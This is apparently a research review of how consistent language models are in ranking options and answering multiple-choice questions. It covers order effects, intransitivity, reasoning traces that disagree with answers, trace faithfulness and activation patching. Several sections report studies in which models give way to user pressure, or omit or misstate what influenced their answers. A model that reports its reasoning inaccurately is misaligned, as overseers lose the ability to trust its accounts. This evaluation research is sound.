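Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that the order in which two acts were presented had a large effect on how models ranked moral wrongs. Five models judged which of two acts was worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical well-being. The researchers took one-sentence scenarios from earlier work, combined them into 21 pairs at each of six levels of severity, and presented every pair in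 both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They used first-token probabilities, without any written reasoning, a method they took from *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025).

In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the model's preferences fitted a single ranking. Random preferences would fit one only 0.24% of the time, so the choices were far from random. But only eight sets (13%) fitted a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the pairs changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

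Averaging hid this instability. When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking, and these four rankings were nearly identical. But they matched none of the individual sets. For example, in one set A might beat B and B might beat C 60% of the time, while A beats C only 40% of the time, which is a cycle. If another set differs only in that A beats C 90% of the time, the average for A over C is 65% and the cycle disappears.

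Only 13 of the 60 sets (22%) fitted a mixture of rankings, which seems to count against Chawla and colleagues' account. But this test was exact, with no allowance for error. Any mixture of rankings must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

A model with probabilities of 99%, 99% and 97% follows one ranking very closely, but it still fails because the left side comes to 1.01. Chawla and colleagues asked only whether a mixture predicts answers better than a single ranking, so both results can be right.

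Even averaging only the two orders of one pair can give an ambiguous result. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models forced to choose express indifference by picking the same position in both orders. Averaging turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and the researchers' statistical models of preference predicted choices better with averaging.

But indifference can't be the whole explanation. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, so a model that applied the deadline would have preferred it. Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum 47–53% of the time, and the researchers traced this even split to position rather than uncertainty.

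Position can also hide a strong preference. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives the example of a model that picks the first of two texts 80% of the time regardless of content. If it chooses the AI-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, it will choose AI-written texts only 58% of the time overall.

Counting how often a model picks the same position after the options are swapped mixes bias with noise. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 did this for 18% of pairs and the smallest for 56%. Random choices would give 50%, so noise could account for most of the smallest model's figure. The largest model's repeated choices clearly showed a bias, because 94% of them were for the first position.

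### From pairs to the full list

Even perfectly transitive pairs do not guarantee that the winner of every pair will win when all the options appear together. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings in each run:

| Share of runs | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C |
| 35% | C, B, A |
| 25% | B, A, C |

In pairwise comparisons, the model chooses B over A in 60% of runs, B over C in 65%, and A over C in 65%. These figures satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and rank B first. When the model chooses from all three options, however, it picks A 40% of the time, C 35% and B only 25%. B therefore comes last, although the pairwise rankings have not changed.

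The longer list can also change the preference itself. Suppose hotel A beats hotel B 55% of the time, B beats hotel C 95% of the time and A beats C 96% of the time. These results fit the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts shares of 54%, 44% and 2% for A, B and C on the full list. If C makes B look better by comparison, as in the attraction effect, the shares might instead be 44%, 54% and 2%. We could not detect this change from the pairs alone. But B's share has risen from 45% against A alone to 54% on the full list, which violates regularity, so no fixed mixture of rankings can explain it.

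Such failures appear to be common in film recommendations. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small open models on choices built from a database of film ratings. The models violated transitivity in 5–13% of cases, but IIA in 30–59%. In 37–65% of cases, they violated the contraction condition, which requires the winner of a long list to also win any shorter list drawn from it that still includes that winner.

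These rates have different baselines, which exaggerates the contrast. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of trios, but they would violate the contraction condition half the time when the shorter list has two options, and more often when it has more. The cycle rates are well below chance, while some of the contraction rates may be close to it. Sen's β, a form of expansion consistency, requires that if two options tie on a short list, the model never selects one without the other when the list is extended. The models violated it in only 4–6% of cases, but there may have been few chances to do so because it applies only to ties.

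Results from pairs alone may therefore make a model look more consistent than it is, though some models are inconsistent on pairs too. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reports that earlier models generally changed their answers when the two options in a pair swapped places, often had cyclic preferences, and were strongly affected by irrelevant options.

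### A protocol for pairs and full lists

The following test of four options combines these checks. It takes 320 short requests.

1. Fix the wording, the temperature and the description of each option. If the full list would reveal anything useful, include that information in every prompt. Give the options random labels.
2. Ask about all six pairs in both orders, 20 times per order.
3. For each pair, check whether both orders favour the same option. Look for cycles within each order, then average the two orders and look again.
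4. Ask about the full list 20 times in each of four rotations, so that every option takes every position once. Compare the odds between the options, and each option's share, with the results from the pairs.

Forty answers per pair give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a split closer than roughly 65–35 is undecided and needs more repeats. For an open-weight model that answers without reasoning first, we can read the answer probabilities directly instead of repeating the question.

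Asking about every pair is important. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes transitivity among three basic requirements for consistent judgements and illustrates a cycle of four items that a check of trios misses. If the model has compared every pair and none is tied, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking trios is enough.

| Explanation | Swapping a pair | Repeating a request | All pairs together | Full list |
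|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stable ranking | Same winner | Few changes | No cycles | Pair winner leads, odds about the same |
| Repeat noise around one ranking | Same winner on average | Many changes | Cycles that fade with more repeats | Pair winner leads on average, odds about the same |
| Order effect | Same position wins | Few changes | Ranking differs between the two orders | Winner depends on the rotation |
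| Mixture of rankings | Same shares | Many changes | Cycles may persist | Pair winner may lose, but no option gains share |
| Preference instability caused by the longer list | Same winner | Few changes | No cycles | Odds shift, and an option may gain share |

More than one explanation can apply at once. Two defensible answers will usually each beat the other options easily, but neither will consistently beat the other. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can produce any of these patterns, including a stable ranking with the wrong answer at the top. If the results match the last row, the next step is to add the remaining options to the leading pair one at a time to see which ones shift the odds.

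## Written reasoning when the answer changes

Pairwise comparisons can show that a longer list changed a model's ranking, but not whether it changed the model's reasoning. A model that picks £54 from a short list and £52 from a longer one may have redone the sum or chosen the wrong letter. To distinguish these cases, we can have the model reason before it sees the options, so that they cannot affect its reasoning. We can also compare the conclusion in its reasoning trace with its final answer.

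### Reasoning before the options appear

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, giving them the same questions with and without options. The table lists the main conditions.

| Text available during the reasoning | How the model answers |
|---|---|
| Question only | Writes its own answer |
| Question only, with options added afterwards | Picks a letter at once, or reasons again and then picks |
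| Question and options | Picks a letter after reasoning |
| Options only | Picks a letter after reasoning |

In further versions, "none of the above" replaced one of the options, which was sometimes the right one.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could reason about the options than when they had to write their own answer. The gap was larger still for reasoning models, which produce a trace by default. (It cannot have been that large for OpenAI's o3, which was right 77% of the time without options.)

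Guessing explains some of this gain. If a model is right 55% of the time without options and 90% of the time with four options, guessing would account for 11 points of the 35-point gap. Nearly every model still did better with options after a correction for guessing. Some of the remaining gain comes from choosing the option nearest to a miscalculated result, which accounted for about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

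Strict marking may also explain part of the difference. A program compared each written answer with the key, and its published code would reject 1/3 if the key listed 0.333. A model that saw 0.333 among the options would avoid this mismatch.

The options also contain information that helps a model find the answer. Qwen3 32B beat chance by 13 points when it saw the options without the question. Gains were much larger when models saw both, so most of the benefit probably came from using the two together, for example by substituting each number into an equation. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores are a good guide to how well a model answers without options, but only if it finishes reasoning before the options appear.

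That design is harder to apply to reasoning models, because most of them reason again once they see the options. It can also produce errors of its own. Models wrote the right answer and then picked a wrong letter in anywhere from 0.8% of cases (Llama 3 8B) to 67.5% (Qwen2.5 32B). Having to reply with a single letter may have caused some of these apparent selection failures, since it is hard to believe that the larger model was so often unable to match its own answer to the right option.

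The way a program extracts the answer from a reply can also create apparent failures. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) describes a reply in which a strict rule found no answer, while another took the letter C from a unit of measurement in the option's text.

### How options change the derivation

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that removing the answer options changed the quality of models' reasoning, not only their final selection. They tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, using HiToM, a set of stories in which characters move objects and sometimes deceive one another. The hardest questions ask what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on through four levels. The answer is always a place named in the story, so it is easy to mark without options.

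| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.549 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.481 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.557 | 0.510 |

Both reasoning models scored about 14 points higher without answer options, even though they could no longer guess from a list. In the traces Gong and colleagues examined, models given options tended to search for reasons to justify one of them, while models without options followed the story step by step.

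The fall for Qwen3-8B without reasoning is weaker evidence that the model relied on the options. A published example has 15 options. If every question has 15, correcting for guessing lowers the score with options from 0.557 to about 0.525, which leaves a fall of only 1.5 points.

Running out of tokens may explain part of the reasoning models' gains. Gong and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens where they could. When options were present, DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of English, so some of those replies may have ended before the model reached an answer. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 0.706 with the options present, higher than it had without them. The options may therefore have done harm partly by making the model reason for too long. That would still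 affect the derivation, but in a different way from leading the model to a wrong conclusion.

Song and colleagues' study of question formats provides more direct evidence, as human graders marked every step of the reasoning. On deduction problems about where people and objects are, GPT-4o reasoned correctly 82% of the time without options. With five options, it also reasoned correctly 82% of the time when the right place was always listed, but only 42% of the time when the right choice was always "something else". In that case it still selected "something else" 84% of the time, so on at least 42% of the problems it made the right choice after faulty reasoning, which scoring only the chosen letter would not have revealed.

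Adding options also changed how often the models reasoned correctly. When the right place was always listed, going from five options to 11 lowered Gemma 7B's share of correctly reasoned problems from 45% to 26%, but raised GPT-4o's from 82% to 86%.

Changing one option can change how a model describes the others. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models the options without the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, explaining that the other three belong in a kitchen. When a gas stove replaced the engine, it picked the bottle, which it had grouped with the kitchen items before, explaining that the other three heat or preserve things.

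Reasoning before seeing the options is not always better for a model. Gong and colleagues tried it as a remedy, having the model reason without the options and then match its conclusion to the list. Accuracy clearly improved on HiToM but not on the other two benchmarks, whose questions are more open-ended. One question is why a girl smiles at another while they watch children play. Without the options, the model reasoned that they might be agreeing to go to the park, which was not on the list. The correct answer, according to the key, is that she is suggesting they make new friends. Here the options help define the question, and hiding them removes information the model needs.

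### When the trace and the answer disagree

The alternative is to leave the options in place and check whether the answer matches the trace. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) did this in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* for answers that changed under pressure from a user. A model first answered a question, then faced eight objections in random order, such as "Are you sure?" or the suggestion of a specific wrong answer. None gave new evidence. After each reply, a judge model read the trace, without the question or the answer key, and recorded which option the trace's conclusion supported. Each reply then fell into one of four classes.

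| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace concludes the right answer | Both right | Right reasoning, wrong answer |
| Trace concludes a wrong answer | Wrong reasoning, right answer | Both wrong |

In one example, the question is where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. When asked "Are you sure?", the model works through the options again in its trace and ends with "The answer is C", but it answers D in its reply.

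The main measure is how often a model's written reasoning still reached the right answer when the model first switched from a right answer to a wrong one. For Qwen3-32B, this happened in about half of cases. With reasoning mode off, the share fell to 13–15%, though the model could still write some working in its reply. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Qwen3-32B | General knowledge: reasoning on, off | MMLU-Pro: reasoning on, off |
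|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 12%, 30% | 18%, 37% |
| First wrong switches | 67, 179 | 40, 82 |
| Trace still right | 34 (51%), 23 (13%) | 20 (50%), 12 (15%) |
| Trace wrong or unclear | 33, 156 | 20, 70 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning causes the gap between trace and answer, but the counts suggest that this is only a small part of the explanation. On the general-knowledge questions, turning reasoning on added 11 switches in which the trace stayed right and removed 123 in which the trace also went wrong. The share of switches with a correct trace rose to half mainly because reasoning prevented most of the others.

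The result varied between models. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons in a separate channel, had a correct trace in 9 of its 17 first switches (53%). Gemma 4 31B, which wrote its reasoning in the reply itself, had one in only 2 of 9 (22%). Both samples are small. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, the share was 8 of 25 (32%), perhaps because the last step of the reasoning is the calculated number itself, which leaves less room for a different answer.

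GPT-4o, as a second judge, agreed with the first on 86 of 100 traces classed as correct reasoning with a wrong answer. It found no clear conclusion in 13 and chose a different option in one. However, both judges read at most 6,000 characters of each trace. If this limit cut off the end of a long trace, both would have missed any change in its conclusion there.

The researchers also measured the probability of each letter immediately after the trace. In 84% of the cases with right reasoning and a wrong answer, the right letter was still the most probable, with an average probability of 0.82. This percentage comes from only 80 cases, but it stayed between 84% and 91% when the researchers varied the words leading up to the letter. In most of these cases, the model could apparently have given the right answer at that point.

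Chance could explain some of these cases. If the program draws letters at random, it will sometimes draw a letter other than the most likely one, even when the others total only 18%, and the researchers had selected cases in which the answer was wrong. None of the eight rounds repeated the question without adding pressure, so the study does not show how often answers would have changed anyway. But the errors were concentrated in rounds where the user suggested a specific wrong answer, which chance alone would not produce. Li and colleagues suggest that the user's letter influenced the reply after the trace had ended.

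Regenerating the answer whenever it disagreed with the trace, with an instruction to follow the trace, lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points on the general-knowledge questions and 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro. Among the cases where this repair took effect, it corrected 13% and harmed 56% on the general-knowledge questions, and corrected 19% and harmed 35% on MMLU-Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the harm to the traces, which under pressure contain the user's wrong option as well as the right one.

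A simpler reason may be that the trace was often wrong when it disagreed with the original answer. If the study counted a repair as harmful when it turned a right answer into a wrong one, the original answer was right in more than half of the disagreements on general knowledge.

Other studies also disagree on whether a model's written reasoning or its final answer is more reliable. *CORA* (2026) reports that when the two conflict in visual reasoning tasks, the answer is more often right. But Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that the reasoning was more often right in Video-R1-7B, a model that answers questions about videos. On one benchmark, it reasoned correctly but answered wrongly on 18.4% of questions, and reasoned wrongly but answered correctly on 2.5%.

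Conflicts seem to be more common when the model chooses from a list. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), an audit of safety tests, found far more in three multiple-choice tests than in one with another format, and none in a test of how models behave as agents. The paper suggests that the multiple-choice format leads models to treat the reasoning step as a formality.

Li and colleagues changed the conversation but kept the answer options fixed. Their study shows that a model can reason its way to the right answer and then give a wrong one, but not how often an added distractor has this effect. A user's objection gives the model a social reason to change its answer, which a fourth option does not.

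### Whether the trace is the model's actual reasoning

We can learn about the model's reasoning by comparing a trace with an answer only if the trace is faithful, meaning it reflects the process that produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful because it has no effect on the answer or because it omits something that affected it.

Reasoning traces can affect answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the trace saying that the model should avoid that item and giving a reason. For Einstein, the reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Across the lists, the expected item then appeared in 7% to 44% of replies, down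 from over 99%.

But parts of a trace may have no effect on the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at different points and made the model answer immediately. For comparison, a second model read the same partial traces and judged which answer, if any, each had indicated. On the fairly easy questions of MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's early answers usually matched its final answer long before the second model could identify it from the trace. On GPQA Diamond, whose questions need several steps, the early answers and the second model's judgements converged on the final answer at about the same rate. The contrast between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B.

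*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found similar results in a related test. Several models' internal activations suggested that they had settled on an answer before they finished writing their reasoning. Replacing the text of the steps written after that point left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing comparable steps elsewhere lowered it more.

This matters for distractors because a model may argue at length against an added option in its trace after it has already settled on another. The argument would then be weak evidence of why the model chose its answer. The trace is better evidence on harder questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task.

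Omissions are harder to detect. In a common test, researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in the trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, but adds that they are still more faithful than models without reasoning training. If distractors work like hints, they could change the answer without appearing in the trace.

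Asking the model why it switched does not reliably reveal the cause. When Hao and colleagues asked why the expected item was missing, the models cited a plausible inserted reason 14% to 71% of the time, and a blatantly hostile one, such as hatred of humans, 1% to 18% of the time. They usually gave an unrelated explanation instead, such as wanting to cover more fields of science.

Balepur and colleagues found some evidence in the traces' favor when they ran three checks on those from the test without questions. GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time, the traces mentioned cues that the researchers had planted in the options, such as duplicates, and few traces failed to support the answer. These results make it less likely that the traces were empty, but a model could pass all three checks and still justify a choice it had made for other reasons. For this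 reason, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, argue that resemblance does not establish faithfulness, and that a test has to intervene on the model and see whether the answer changes.

When a model switches its answer, a reasoning trace that reaches a different conclusion is reasonable evidence that the written derivation changed, especially on hard questions, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the change.

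### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested a perturbation that resembles a distractor more closely than a user's objection does. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate microeconomics problems with and without a short passage that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. The passages had a median length of 37 words, compared with 226 for the problems. The problems had no answer options, and each had a single verified answer. Each model answered every version five times, with and without a request to explain its answer.

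The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. When models were asked to explain their answers, a judge model also graded the reasoning against a worked solution and checked whether the final answer followed from that reasoning.

| Replies with an explanation requested | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
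| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Correct reasoning fell almost as much as correct answers, while the rate at which answers matched the reasoning barely changed. If the passage had mostly made models reason correctly but answer wrongly, the figure in the last row would have fallen about as much as the one in the first. It fell by 1.3 points, which is not significant, and the margin of error extends to a fall of about 3 points. More frequent mismatches between reasoning and answer could therefore explain less than a quarter of the lost accuracy, unless the passage also prevented other kinds of mismatch.

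This is nearly the opposite of what happened when users objected. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the kind of perturbation may also matter. The passage was part of the problem from the start, so a model could use it in its derivation, whereas the user objected after the model had solved the question once.

The comparison is weaker because Li and colleagues examined the trace that came before the answer, while Akimitsu's judge assessed the explanation in the reply. A reasoning model may settle on an answer in a separate trace before it writes that explanation, and the explanation would then naturally agree with the answer.

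Models that reason by default were more accurate overall than models without a reasoning mode. The passage lowered their accuracy by 11.4 points, compared with 13.9 for models without a reasoning mode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With the passage, models that reason by default answered slightly less consistently across the five repeats. Models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent but often repeated the same wrong answer, so a consistent answer did not show that a model had ignored the passage.

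Distracting text is probably more harmful when it resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as distracting text became more similar to the question, models wrote longer reasoning and gave fewer correct answers. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the extra reasoning apparently came from checking whether similar text was useful, not just from processing more text.

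### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have applied the two-by-two classification to answers that changed after a distractor was added. Song and colleagues came closest, but they reported separate totals for reasoning and selection, which give only the minimum number of problems with right reasoning and a wrong answer. They also asked each question only once, so they could not separate the effect of the longer list from random variation between runs.

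The experiment would start with questions that a model reliably answers correctly from a short list of options. The researchers would add a wrong option at the end, so that the others keep their letters, and ask each version many times. A judge would read each full reasoning trace, without the final answer, and record the text of the option the trace supports. Whenever the model switched from the right answer to another original option, the researchers would check whether the trace had switched too. They would also repeat the short version to measure how often each kind of switch happens by chance.

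This would still not show whether the trace caused the answer. To test that, the researchers could save the traces written for each list and insert them before a request to choose from either list. The table shows two invented results for how often the model picks the right answer, A, over the competing answer, B.

| Trace written for | Choosing from | If C alters the reasoning | If C alters the selection |
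|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | 90% | 90% |
| A and B | A, B and C | 89% | 71% |
| A, B and C | A and B | 71% | 89% |
| A, B and C | A, B and C | 70% | 70% |

Adding C in the ordinary way produces the same drop, from 90% to 70%, in both cases. In the first case, the drop occurs when the model answers from reasoning it wrote with C in the list, even if C has since been removed. In the second, it occurs when C is in the list at the time of answering, even if the model wrote its reasoning before C was added.

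In a study of visual questions, Huang, Huang and colleagues kept each saved trace fixed, shuffled the options and asked for the answer again. One model, trained on examples of written reasoning, gave the same answer only 6% to 31% of the time, depending on the benchmark. They attribute this to traces that end with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)", which refers to a different option after the shuffle. Keeping each option's original letter avoids this problem. Removing the final answer from the trace would show whether the model is using the reasoning or just copying the last line.

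The experiment would need many questions, because switches caused by one added option are rare. At the rates Teng and colleagues measured for Jev, collecting 100 switches would take about 2,900 questions, and nearly 40 of the switches could be noise. Reasoning models might switch more or less often. Choosing questions on which the two leading options are close would produce more switches per request, but the results would apply only to close cases.

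## Internal activations when the answer changes

A reasoning trace can omit whatever changed the answer. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the activations, the numbers the network computes before it outputs an answer letter. The network keeps a vector for every position in the prompt, and each of its few dozen layers adds to it. The vector at the last position, after the last layer, is the h that determines each letter's score.

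Two kinds of component make these additions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at a single position. An attention head brings in information from other positions, and a layer usually has dozens of heads. Each head computes a query vector q at the position it is updating, and a key k and a value v at that position and every earlier one. It gives position j the weight

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

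where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. If one weight is close to 1, the head in effect copies information from that position.

### Reading activations and replacing them

A linear probe tests whether activations contain a piece of information. Researchers record an activation x on many prompts, label each one (for example, by whether an option is correct), and fit a vector w and a constant b so that w · x + b predicts the label. If the probe also predicts the labels of new prompts, the information can be read from the activations. But the model may not use it, as *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) points out. For example, a probe might detect that "Canberra" has eight letters even if the model doesn't use this to choose its answer.

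Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the answer. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save the activations from the first prompt, then run the second again with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that affects the answer. The size of the effect is

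recovery = (L_patched − L_target) / (L_source − L_target)

where L is the log-odds of "Paris" over "Rome", the source is the Eiffel Tower prompt and the target is the Colosseum prompt. A recovery of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the patch moved the log-odds all the way to their value in the source run.

### From option text to answer letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used these methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, with questions from six MMLU topics on which it did well. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the right letter. A head in layer 24 moved information from the text of the right option to the last position. Other heads used this information to attend to the letter beside that option and copy it to the output.

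Matching an answer to its letter is a separate skill from identifying the answer. A Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters was right 32% of the time when the researchers scored the options' text, but only 26% of the time when they scored the letters, close to the 25% expected by chance. This model evidently had a little knowledge that it could not express as a letter.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a similar route in three small open models. They patched activations between two versions of the same question, for example with the right answer at A in one and at B in the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, replacing the vector at the last position changed the chosen letter only from about layer 24 onwards, and a single attention head in that layer produced most of the effect. Later layers made the chosen letter more probable. When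 the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo at first favoured A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29.

To separate letter-matching from knowledge, Wiegreffe and colleagues also asked questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Several models answered these almost perfectly but did much worse on MMLU, so the researchers attribute the MMLU errors to the difficulty of the questions. However, matching a letter to an obvious answer may be easier than matching one to an answer the model only slightly prefers. The patching also covered only questions that the models answered correctly, so it shows how the route works only when it succeeds.

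Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined when Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B select an answer. Their probes could identify the winning option from activations just after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". They then shuffled the letters and left the text in place to test whether the probes were detecting the option or its letter. Just after the list, the probes still identified the winner's position but not its new letter, while close to the answer they identified the letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and attach a letter to it later. Wong and colleagues report that patching along the probes' directions supports this account.

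### When a head finds the right option and the output does not

If a model chooses an option before its letter, it might choose correctly and still give the wrong letter. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases by reading an answer from individual attention heads. For each head, they took the dot product of the query at the last position with the key at the end of each option's line, and counted the option with the largest product as the head's answer. They picked the best head using 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

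The table shows some of their results for base models, which have had no instruction training. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of correct answers that stayed correct after the options were shuffled.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy: output, best head | Still right after a shuffle: output, best head |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 59.1%, 62.5% | 82%, 81% |
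| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 39.2%, 64.0% | 57%, 85% |
| Llama 3 70B, MMLU | 75.3%, 74.5% | 91%, 89% |
| Llama 3 70B, HellaSwag | 82.5%, 82.1% | 92%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, HaluDialogue | 18.9%, 68.7% | 62%, 82% |

(HellaSwag asks for the best continuation of a short text, and HaluDialogue is about dialogue. The best head could differ before and after the shuffle.)

The gap between the best head and the output is largest where the output is barely more accurate than chance. Every question had four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. Random guessing among all six would be right 17% of the time, so Llama 3.1 70B's 18.9% on HaluDialogue suggests trouble with the format more than subtle errors in choosing an answer. Worked examples in the prompt recovered some of the lost accuracy. Llama 3 70B's output was already good on both benchmarks in the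 table, and its best head was no better there. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, the best head was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the output.

When Tulchinskii and colleagues set the outputs of all such heads in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the model needs these heads to answer. To explain why the output was wrong when the best head was right, they suggest that later layers often override the information, which would be a selection failure inside the network. Zeroing the heads does not establish this explanation.

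### How an added option could cause a selection failure

A model that has correctly worked out £54 could still fail at several points on this route. The heads that select an option might attend to the line with £52, later heads might attach the wrong letter, or the last layers might favour a letter for reasons unrelated to its option. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that the choice of labels also affected the copying step in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, whose copying heads attended more decisively to a single label with some sets of labels than with others.

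An added option can also interfere through the attention weights, because they must sum to 1. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to £54 and 20% to £52, and that full attention to either price would add 5 nats to the log-odds of that price over the other. The head then contributes 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 nats to the log-odds of £54 over £52. If a new option takes 10% of the attention and favours neither price, the old options keep 72% and 18%. Their ratio is still 4 to 1, but the head now contributes only 2.7 nats.

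The dilution of attention inside the network has therefore shifted the odds in the output. If the other components together favour £52 by 2.8 nats, the total goes from 0.2 nats in favour of £54 to 0.1 nats against it, and the answer switches to £52 even though the model's calculation of the price has not changed. These figures are invented, and real networks have many heads and further processing after each one, but they show how an option with almost no chance of being chosen could still change the answer.

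### Patching an answer that changed

The closest experiment to date used persuasion instead of an added option. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models from four open families factual questions with four options. One version of each prompt contained a passage arguing for a particular wrong option, and the other had a neutral sentence in its place. The options and their order stayed the same. For the patching, they used cases in which the passage made a model switch to the wrong option, taken from questions that all four models answered correctly with the neutral sentence.

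They then ran the persuasive prompt again, each time replacing the output of one head or MLP with its output from the neutral run. Most replacements had almost no effect, but a few heads in the middle layers restored much of the right answer's probability. In Llama 3, the head with the largest effect was in layer 17. It copies whichever option it attends to, and the persuasive passage had shifted its attention to the wrong one. Sun and colleagues traced this shift to earlier heads that respond to keywords in the passage.

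They conclude that persuasion reroutes the choice without a general loss of factual knowledge. The patching shows that the change passes through these heads, but it does not prove that the persuaded run still contained the right answer, because the replacement came from the neutral run and brought that run's choice with it. Probing the unpatched persuaded run would test this better. The models replied with a single letter, so the result may not apply to models that reason in writing before they answer.

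The study shows why a changed answer is poor evidence that the model's knowledge changed. The weights, which store what the model learned in training, are the same in both runs, and a few attention heads can account for much of the difference in output.

### Activations that move while the answer stays the same

The reverse can also happen. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, altered images and measured how far a model's activations moved, a change they call representation drift. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-2B on a set of multiple-choice questions, with drift expressed as a percentage of the typical distance between activations for two unrelated images.

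| Change to the image | Answers changed | Average drift |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted sideways or vertically by a few pixels | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Rotated | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Text added, such as "Answer is X" | 19.2% | 77.7% |

These averages include cases in which the answer changed, but some of the large drift for added text probably occurred where the answer stayed the same. The average distance was 0.177, on a scale where unrelated images are 0.228 apart. If all the drift had come from the 19.2% of cases in which the answer changed, the distance in those cases would have had to average about 0.92, four times the distance between unrelated images.

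The size of the drift is harder to interpret. Wani and colleagues measured it from freely written replies, so a different wording of the same answer would also count as drift. When they measured activations before the reply, added text still caused much more drift than shifting the image, but the distance was only 0.08. Some drift is also appropriate, since the activations of a model that can read should change when text is added to an image.

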